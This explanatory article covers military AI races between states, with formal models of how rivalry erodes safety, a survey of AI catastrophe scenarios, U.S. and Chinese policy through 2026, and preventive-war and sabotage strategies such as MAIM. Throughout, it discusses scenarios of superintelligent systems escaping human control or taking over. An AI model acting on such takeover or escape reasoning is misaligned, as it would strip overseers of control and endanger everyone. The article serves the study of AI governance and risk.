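# Competing military AI programmes, great-power war and the prospects for human recovery

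## What a world of rival AI powers is, and what recovery would mean

In writing about advanced AI, a multipolar world is one in which several states or other actors hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest, whereas in a unipolar world one actor can. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI systems. Whether humanity could recover depends on which of these happens and on what recovery means.

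### One power or several

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the distinction between unipolar and multipolar outcomes its usual form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to build machines far more intelligent than humans would be so far ahead that nobody could stop it. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination" (quoted in *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion hosted by Katja Grace, 2014). The outcome is unipolar if one project gains that lead and uses it, and probably multipolar if several projects advance close together.

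A unipolar world could form without conquest. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used the word "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control such things as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He saw a large benefit in its ability to end arms races, but a matching danger that no outside state could correct a bad one. Today, when a state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better model. He also warned about attempts to create a singleton by force in a multipolar world whose other members still have significant power, which comes close to describing a military race for AI.

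The bar for a unipolar world is high. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, holds that human civilisation has always been multipolar, even during American primacy after the Cold War, because other nations and corporations could still check the United States. Members of Grace's reading group looked for historical cases of decisive advantage and could not agree on any. One proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men brought down empires; others replied that disease and large numbers of local allies were responsible for much of their success. The same member also proposed the American atomic monopoly of 1945, but the reply was that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, so a few ruined cities might not have finished it. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective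 Altruism Forum, adds that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them, which means a state can have AI good enough to wreck its rivals and still live in a multipolar world.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, count superintelligences instead of states, and offer a simple condition for a single winner. Suppose one AI system gets under way first and a second follows after a lag, LT. The first needs a time AT to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower an undefended rival. The second needs a time DT to put up a defence. The outcome is unipolar when

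AT < LT + DT.

They then treat the three times as uncertain and normally distributed. With an average lag of 60 units, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is nearly certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. Longer head starts and faster attacks therefore favour a single winner over many. The model assumes that a decisive attack can be found, but Rendall and colleagues report disagreement over whether even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent.

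Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein lean towards thinking that several superintelligences would be safer than one. If each has a ten per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's, then a single winner would probably be misaligned, while about a tenth of a large population would be aligned. This argument requires the chances to be independent, but rival programmes that copy one another's methods may well succeed or fail together. The two philosophers also concede that long wars among the systems could leave humanity as a "civilian casualty", a risk that matters a good deal when the systems come out of military programmes.

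### Two kinds of military AI programme

A state can add AI to its existing forces for intelligence analysis, targeting, drones or command. Most of this is narrow AI, which is restricted to specific domains. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars of international relations have studied narrow AI far more than broader kinds. The main worries are that automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and that a weaker state that is losing ground might let machines decide on nuclear launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.

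A state can also race to build AGI (artificial general intelligence), which does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, or superintelligence, which is far better than humans at nearly all of them. It would do so because it hopes for, or fears, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and progress becomes very fast. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that the American government fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a national race to superintelligence would likely aim at a decisive strategic advantage, and opposes the strategy. It also lists unsettled questions about that aim: which weapons would provide the advantage, how intelligent the AI would have to be, and whether propaganda and persuasion could secure the advantage without any attack.

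A state can spend heavily on military AI without racing to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) describes the dominant view in American politics as a wish to keep a general technological lead over China, which need not include such a race. Rivals may struggle to tell the two apart, since AI capabilities are much harder to count than planes or missiles.

Which kind of programme matters more depends on what one expects of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power, because automated research would turn even a small lead into one that nobody could close. The extinction camp expects similarly fast progress but thinks that humans will lose control of the resulting AI. The replacement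 camp expects AI to take over much of human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all others. If the replacement camp is right, the world stays multipolar, and the military danger lies mainly in the AI that armed forces adopt.

As of October 2026, the matter is still open. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade and a few say it has already arrived. They think the work coding agents now do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

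### Catastrophe, collapse and lock-in

A global catastrophe does serious harm to people across the world; some authors set the threshold at ten million deaths. Collapse is the breakdown of industrial society across most of the world, with survivors, and extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord's examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. The dictatorship would be a case of lock-in, in which a political order or set of values becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it.

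Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose harm would be both global and terminal. His examples of terminal outcomes for one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment. A disaster can therefore be terminal for humanity even if most people survive it.

This makes the death toll a poor guide to whether recovery is possible. Suppose that a nuclear war and the famine after it killed five billion of the world's roughly eight billion people. The three billion left would be about as many as were alive in 1960, and if enough farmland, knowledge and machinery survived, their descendants could rebuild. Now suppose that one state's AI disabled every rival's forces in a week of cyberattacks, killing a few thousand people. If that state's ruler then set up surveillance that no opposition could ever get past, recovery would be impossible even though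 almost everyone had survived.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises the scheme for assigning the worst violence of history to a lesser category and, by definition, leaving genocide out of the existential one. This is a strong objection against anyone who takes "recoverable" to mean "tolerable", because five billion deaths would be the worst event in human history whatever came next.

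In practice, nobody could tell at the time whether a collapse was existential, because that depends on what the survivors manage afterwards. A collapse also need not be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions wear down economic and political structures until they pass a critical threshold. Bales explicitly assumes that the world stays multipolar and works out a similar case, in which cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons and concentrated wealth each make the others worse. A long rivalry could do this kind of damage without a great war.

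### Three tests of recovery

Recovery can mean passing any of three tests. The population test is whether survivors persist and their numbers grow again. The industry test is whether industrial civilisation returns, with working power grids, factories and long-distance trade. The control test is whether people, including later generations, can decide how the world is run and correct their mistakes.

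A world can recover in one sense but not in another. For example, a farming population might regrow for centuries without rebuilding industry, or factories might run well under AI systems that don't take orders from humans.

The control test needs the most care, because humans are still literally in charge under a dictator. A world ruled by a dictator still fails the test, since nearly everyone alive, and everyone born afterwards, has no say. A world government that its citizens can vote out would pass, even though it is unipolar. An order that is decent but unchangeable is harder to judge. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* separates permanent social orders that are plainly horrible from those that are not, and puts "okay" values that nobody can improve in the second group. An unchangeable order fails the control test even if life under it is pleasant. Someone who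 thinks that humanity should find good values and then make them permanent will reject that verdict.

### Four end states

A contest between military AI programmes could leave the world in one of four broad conditions.

| End state | Population | Industry | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A damaged world that still functions | Reduced, able to regrow | Damaged but working | Kept, and still divided among rivals |
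| A collapse with survivors | Far smaller; regrowth uncertain | Lost; rebuilding uncertain | Kept, unless AI systems outlast the collapse |
| AI systems outside human control | Anything from extinction to billions alive | May continue without people in charge | Lost |
| A victor's fixed rule | Perhaps barely reduced | Largely intact | Held by a few and closed to everyone else |

The boundaries between these conditions are loose, and one can lead to another. A damaged world may still contain the programmes that damaged it, so the same contest can start again. A collapse could leave some AI systems running. A single estimate of "the chance of recovery" would be of little use, because the obstacles differ between the middle two rows. After a collapse, the hard question is whether people can rebuild industry, but after a loss of control, industry may be intact and still not help them.

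### An early survey of researchers

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, gives specialists' estimates of how likely war is compared with other ways AI might lead to existential catastrophe. In August 2020 the survey went to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. It asked respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had already happened, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

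A separate scenario was a war between humans, made worse by developments in AI, that causes an existential catastrophe which would not have occurred without those developments. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons. The other scenarios were a takeover by one hostile AI system, a takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual shift towards goals that are easy to measure but nobody really holds, and misuse of AI outside such a war.

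The median probabilities for the five named scenarios were all between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent. Respondents rated war about as likely as scenarios that had received far more attention. But they disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was 2 on a scale from 0, meaning they had picked answers at random, to 6, meaning they were as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die.

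The survey results are shares of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, not forecasts of war. Someone who put that total risk at 10 per cent and gave war a tenth of it would be assigning a 1 per cent chance to an existential catastrophe through war. The survey's categories also leave gaps. A war that began with a false alarm or a machine's error fits poorly under "deliberate" action, and a race that ended with AI systems in control would presumably count as a takeover, even if military rivalry had caused it. The researchers advised treating the results only as signposts. The sample leans towards people who already took the danger seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* raised a related problem with earlier surveys of AI experts, that people who think the whole issue is stupid may not return them.

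A much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, found that the median machine-learning researcher put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10 per cent. That figure covers every route to extinction, with no separate estimate for war. Martin started from the 2020 results, read the respondents' descriptions of their "other" scenarios, and divided the catastrophes that human decisions might cause into war, totalitarianism, decay and a class of less obvious losses. Martin scored war as the biggest threat of the four, but describes the scores as initial intuition and judgement.

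## How rivalry leads programmes to cut safety

A state that wants its AI to behave properly has to test it, look for faults and hold back systems it doesn't trust. This takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. Two states may therefore both build carelessly even though both would prefer careful development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this problem.

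### A model of the race

In a simple model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. After that, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

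A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader wants as much safety as it can afford, but if it is too careful the follower can overtake by being less careful. To beat a leader with safety s, the follower has to drop its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and is worth 1 − e to the follower, for an expected payoff of s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

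s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

If the leader's safety is higher than Δ/e, a rival gains by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result without the intermediate step.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader tried for 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which is worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by staying behind. If enmity rises to 1 with the same lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain full safety. The follower never overtakes in any of these cases, but in the first two the leader cuts safety because the follower could otherwise do so.

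To work out how dangerous races are on average, the model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than risk-taking. When µ is close to 0, corner-cutting decides the race and no team takes any precautions. With enmity at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
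|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know its own capability might have won without cutting safety, and then the cut would add risk for no gain. A team that knows it is weak would rarely have won anyway, so it has little to lose by gambling on lower safety. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Either of these two informed cases can be the more dangerous. With two teams and both enmity and µ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if each knows both.

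Adding teams raises the danger when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and also when they know every team's capability. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, since only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. For two fully informed teams with µ at 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent.

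These percentages are illustrative and depend mostly on a few assumptions, one of which is that safety always slows development. Rendall and colleagues agree that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, but the trade-off may be milder for ordinary weapons. An army wants a drone that hits the right target, so some safety testing also makes the drone a better weapon. Testing whether a system will stop behaving well once it has the power to do so brings no such immediate benefit.

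The model also assumes that only first place matters and that teams can neither negotiate nor attack each other. If AI spreads gradually and second place is tolerable, teams have less reason to gamble. But the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous their choices are, whereas real governments will disagree about what is safe. Rendall and colleagues point out that the least cautious government may then determine the outcome for everyone.

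The model also leaves out recovery, because it gives every disaster a value of zero. If people can rebuild some of what they lost, so that a disaster leaves every team with a value d, the same calculation gives a safety level of Δ(1 − d)/e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, raising d from 0 to 0.25 lowers the leading team's safety level from 0.4 to 0.3 and raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 70 per cent. Teams that expect their country to recover have less reason to be careful. Preparing for recovery could therefore make disaster more likely, but only to the extent that governments count on those preparations.

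### Where a national race could end

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. The case for racing depends on both assumptions. They argue that a rival that understands the stakes has a motive to attack the project before it is finished. If the project survives, the state still has to keep control of the superintelligence. If it does, the few people in charge of the system will have overwhelming power at home, which may end the democracy they set out to defend.

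Those who race to build military AI because they expect a decisive advantage also have good reason to expect that the AI will be hard to control. Rivals could match a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability. A sudden leap would also give researchers the least time to develop new methods of control.

A government might race even if it thinks its own superintelligence could escape control. In an example from the paper, American leaders believe that theirs has a 10 per cent chance of escaping, and that China has a 20 per cent chance of building one if they hold back. They consider a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control, which corresponds to an enmity of 1 in the race model. They therefore build, because the first risk is smaller. If they put China's chance below 10 per cent, they would hold back by the same reasoning.

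Katzke and Futerman call this rivalry a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In the more familiar prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The paper's table reverses these last two payoffs, which contradicts its text. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine.

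On these numbers, even fairly poor verification would be enough. According to the paper, limits on superintelligence projects could probably be verified, because the projects would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because inspectors could hardly tell military uses from civilian ones without learning secrets. If that is right, two states could agree not to build superintelligence and still compete over drones.

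The argument's weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone. Leaders who are confident of controlling superintelligence might put it at 12, which would return them to a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), another game-theoretic analysis, finds that a moratorium becomes possible once the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about control, and their beliefs may differ. Amadori and colleagues expect leaders who see only an ordinary technological race to consider coordination on the scale of nuclear arms control unjustified. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes that leaders are not confused about which kind of race they are in.

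The forecast is bleaker if states never coordinate and the dominance camp is right about automated research. The leader would then be able to overpower everyone, unless it lost control of its systems or a rival that was falling behind started a war. Smaller states have little chance of competing. One could ally with a superpower, but it would need its patron to win, keep control of its AI and avoid a ruinous war, and it would have no recourse if the patron later turned on it. If progress stalls before AI takes over most AI research, the outcome is much harder to predict.

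Rendall and colleagues see much the same dangers but pay more attention to how a race damages safety work. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem and draws money and researchers away from it. It also makes governments more secretive, and American and Chinese scientists find it harder to work together on safety. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang's warning that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is to fall behind. They don't treat any of this as inevitable, since a state that finds a way to align AI has every reason to give it to its rivals. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

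Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. In June 2024 he argued that the United States should compete fiercely, because a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead to work on safety. The race model partly supports him, since a large enough lead allows full safety. But the lead has to last, and the leader has to choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would, given how little concern the Trump administration has shown for whether superintelligence is aligned. Katzke and Futerman add that spies could close the gap cheaply by stealing a finished model. They also note that China is least likely to attack if it thinks it can win the race, but in that case the race is close and there is little lead to use.

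Some evidence comes from simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of "Intelligence Rising", in which players explore possible AI futures. The people who ran the games over four years reported that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risk. However, players are not governments, and the designers' ideas about AI shape what can happen in a game.

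### Whether states are racing

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued an AI strategy titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". It was one of three coordinated memoranda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a speech on the programme three days later. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Hegseth's memo as telling commanders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is an unusually plain official statement of the trade-off in the race model.

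However, the memo is about adopting AI throughout the armed forces, not racing to superintelligence. The aims listed in Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) include more experiments with AI models inside the department and fewer bureaucratic obstacles to using them. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thought the department had used too little AI. The department planned to put commercial language models such as Grok on both its classified and unclassified networks.

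In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare report on how such projects treat safety. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises its main findings. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, a figure that *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports.

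These systems have serious uses. Examples in Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the audit, include target recognition for uncrewed vessels, AI agents for cyber operations, and agents that help Marine units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters. Still, the survey is only weak evidence that rivalry caused the gaps. Most of the ten teams had taken at least first steps towards the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and were never binding. Some oversight offices are also understaffed in places that have no rival.

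The Pentagon has kept up the pace since. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and two months later *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had received near-term deadlines for it. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office", but said that only the name had changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). An executive order from September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under the new wording, one Air Force command has a "super intelligence" strategy that consists largely of tidying up data and training staff (ExecutiveGov, *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*). Anyone who reads the new terms as a declared race to superintelligence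 will overestimate American intentions.

American policy is not consistently competitive. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his government has repeatedly loosened export controls on AI chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to racing. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, by ISS African Futures, a forecasting programme at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, describes a case that points the other way, in which Washington temporarily blocked exports of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, then gave way for fear of losing its narrow lead over China. If that account is right, the US government accepted a known danger to protect its position in the race.

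China also wants military AI. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Neither AI leadership nor intelligent warfare requires superintelligence. Judging by China's public statements and behaviour, and by the absence of the secrecy and strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, Rendall and colleagues conclude that it is not yet racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has studied the rhetoric of the race and calls the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies that treat China as a threat.

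The words "in public" matter here because a government could hide its intentions. Rendall and colleagues point to an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that there is no real race yet, but they see the first signs of interest from superpower governments. A mistaken belief that a race is under way can also start one. If Beijing concludes that Washington is racing, it may feel forced to race as well, as happens in a trust dilemma when the two sides stop trusting each other.

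Other countries mostly have more modest aims. Chatham House sees growing dual-use AI industries, which sell to both armies and civilians, in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. It distinguishes the race to build the most advanced AI from the races to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it. The United States and China are far ahead in the first, while China and smaller countries are better placed in the other two. In April 2026 Ukrainian officials announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones alone. Military AI of this kind doesn't require the world's best model, so the number of capable programmes may well grow even if only two countries could ever race to superintelligence.

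On this evidence, countries are competing to put AI into their armed forces, and the United States, at least, has officially favoured speed over caution. There is much less evidence that any government is committed to a race to superintelligence. AI companies are developing more capable systems anyway, and leading American ones now seek defence contracts, so a government that decided to race would have existing work to build on.

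### Whether rivalry can make the world safer

Some analysts think that competition has benefits that these models miss. In a chapter of a 2025 RAND volume called *Racing toward clarity*, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could enhance strategic stability. Rendall and colleagues cite her chapter among works on how AGI might prevent wars. AGI could supply better information and help monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone than human leaders to the emotions and errors behind some wars.

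This might be true of a finished and trustworthy AGI, but the race to build it comes first. If states know more about each other's strength, they are less likely to start a war that both expect to win. In the race model, however, the same knowledge leads a programme that is only narrowly ahead to cut safety. Learning each other's strength sooner could therefore make war less likely and loss of control more likely, and nobody has a good way to tell which effect is larger.

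ISS African Futures argues that rough equality in AI between the United States and China is good news, because neither would accept rules while the other was far ahead. The article puts the gap at seven months, or a 2.7 per cent difference in model performance. It bases its argument on the history of nuclear weapons, which a state used in war only while it alone had them. Once the Soviet Union caught up, the threat of mutual destruction restrained both sides, and they later negotiated treaties and a system of inspection.

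The same programme produces economic forecasts, but these do not test the argument that parity prevents a violent world. Its worst scenario, of successive wars, has China's economy 60 per cent larger than America's in 2050, against 22 per cent in the standard forecast. That is an estimate of who would gain from such a world. The argument rests on the nuclear analogy, which is a single example and involved some luck, since the Cuban missile crisis came between the first Soviet bomb test in 1949 and the opening of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. Mutual fear of attack was enough to keep nuclear weapons unused because they don't escape from their owners, but it would not stop an AI system that neither side controls.

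In the race model, parity is the worst case. If the lead is zero, so is the leader's safety, and disaster is certain at any level of enmity above zero. But the model does not allow for negotiation, which parity is supposed to make possible. Two equal rivals may therefore be the most likely to reach an agreement and the most dangerous if they don't. ISS African Futures concedes that effective rules may come only after a major AI crisis, when it could be too late.

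## Why a state might attack a rival's AI programme first

In the race model, teams can skimp on safety but cannot attack each other. Governments can attack, and a government that expects to lose an AI race may prefer to fight before its rival finishes. That would be a preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. War badly harms both sides, so an explanation of preventive war also has to show why they wouldn't make a deal instead.

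### Why a deal may fail

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a strong state with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. If the weak state handed over about 80 per cent of what the two would fight over, both would be better off, because neither would pay for the war. The post builds on the work of the political scientist James Fearon, whose *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gave two main reasons why rational governments sometimes miss such deals.

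One reason a state might attack first is that rivals may disagree about who would win a war, since states hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their strengths. AI makes such disagreements harder to resolve because outsiders cannot easily measure its capabilities and developers may keep their best models to themselves.

The other is the commitment problem. A state whose power is growing can promise to keep treating its neighbour as it does today, but no court or police force above states can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand more. The neighbour can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

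A declining state may attack even if neither side is mistaken or bent on conquest. In Fearon's account, it fears a future invasion less than the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. Before the First World War, for example, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and destabilised Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself thinks that preventive motives made Berlin readier to risk war in 1914, but doubts that they caused the war by themselves.

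Superintelligence could make the problem much worse, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore every treaty it had signed. According to the LessWrong post, a country that develops superintelligence alone has a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining such an advantage. The post also notes that rivals could be content with another country's superintelligence if they knew it would share the benefits and leave them alone, but they have no way to be sure.

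More openness would help with the first of Fearon's two problems, private information, but not necessarily with the second, commitment. A government that learns exactly how far behind it is may become more willing to attack. It would help if the leading state could bind itself not to exploit its lead. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, and that European powers that gained territory sometimes let others gain too. A leading AI power could similarly share its models or chips. The LessWrong post suggests better lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, or an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. Such an AI would reassure a rival only if the rival could inspect it and be confident that nobody would retrain it.

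### A worked case

Suppose that a state's chance of winning a war is p₁ today and will fall to p₂. Let c be the war costs of both sides together, measured as a share of what is at stake. In a simplified version of the argument, the declining state prefers war when

p₁ − p₂ > c.

Suppose the stakes are worth 1 to each side, and a state's chance of winning them by war is p₁ today but will fall to p₂ if it waits. War today is worth p₁ minus the state's own costs. If it waits, its rival will concede at most what the rival would lose by fighting, which is p₂ plus the rival's costs. The state therefore does better to fight today if the fall in its chance of winning, p₁ − p₂, is larger than the two sides' combined costs.

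Fearon's own condition for preventive war counts only the declining state's costs, gives less weight to the future than to the present, and assumes that the rising state will later take everything it can get. The simplified version assumes instead that the rising state will be as generous as it can be. For governments that take a long view, this makes war look less attractive than it does in Fearon's model.

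Now suppose that a rival's AI programme will cut a state's chance of winning from 0.50 to 0.05, a fall of 0.45. A war without nuclear retaliation would have combined costs of 0.2, so attacking pays. With nuclear retaliation the costs are 1.5, which is more than everything at stake was worth, and attacking does not pay. If the chance of retaliation is q, the expected costs are

0.2(1 − q) + 1.5q = 0.2 + 1.3q.

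This is less than 0.45 only if q is less than about 0.19, so the state should attack only if it thinks nuclear retaliation is less than about 19 per cent likely.

These numbers are invented, and two changes to the assumptions alter the result considerably. The calculation assumes that war would permanently stop the rival from gaining the advantage, but a strike on data centres may only delay its programme. If the rival has an even chance of rebuilding and gaining the same advantage anyway, the attack prevents only half of the expected fall, or 0.225. The threshold then drops from 19 per cent to about 2 per cent.

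The calculation also assumes that a later war would harm the rival as much as one today. If the finished AI would protect the rival from nuclear retaliation, the rival would have little to fear from a later war and would concede less to avoid it. In that case, the threshold rises to about 38 per cent if the two sides share the losses evenly. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent should therefore accept about twice as much risk to stop the programme, provided that an attack would stop it.

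### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrained both sides in the Cold War. Under MAIM, no state dares to bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project.

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not the rival can control it, so other states have a reason to stop the project in either case. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that they have the means. Spies could get into most AI companies through a single unknown flaw in the messaging software Slack or in an iPhone, and nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Attackers could begin quietly and escalate if that failed:

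| Step | What an attacker might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages, spy on staff devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disable data centres or their power plants, delete code |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
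| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centres, threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to keep the situation stable, because a government that knows its project will fail has little reason to start it. This would work without a treaty as long as states understood their situation. They also expect that cyberattacks would usually be enough to stop a project. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a saboteur could make a model turn out badly without leaving obvious traces. The result would be a stalemate that delays superintelligence and prevents any one state from taking over. They call their wider plan the "Multipolar Strategy".

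To maintain the stalemate, rivals should agree on what each step of escalation means, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They should also build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Inspections would help states avoid attacking ordinary AI services. An AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether anyone there was building a dangerous new model, so the site's other secrets would stay protected. The three do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but hope it will give states time to set up such checks.

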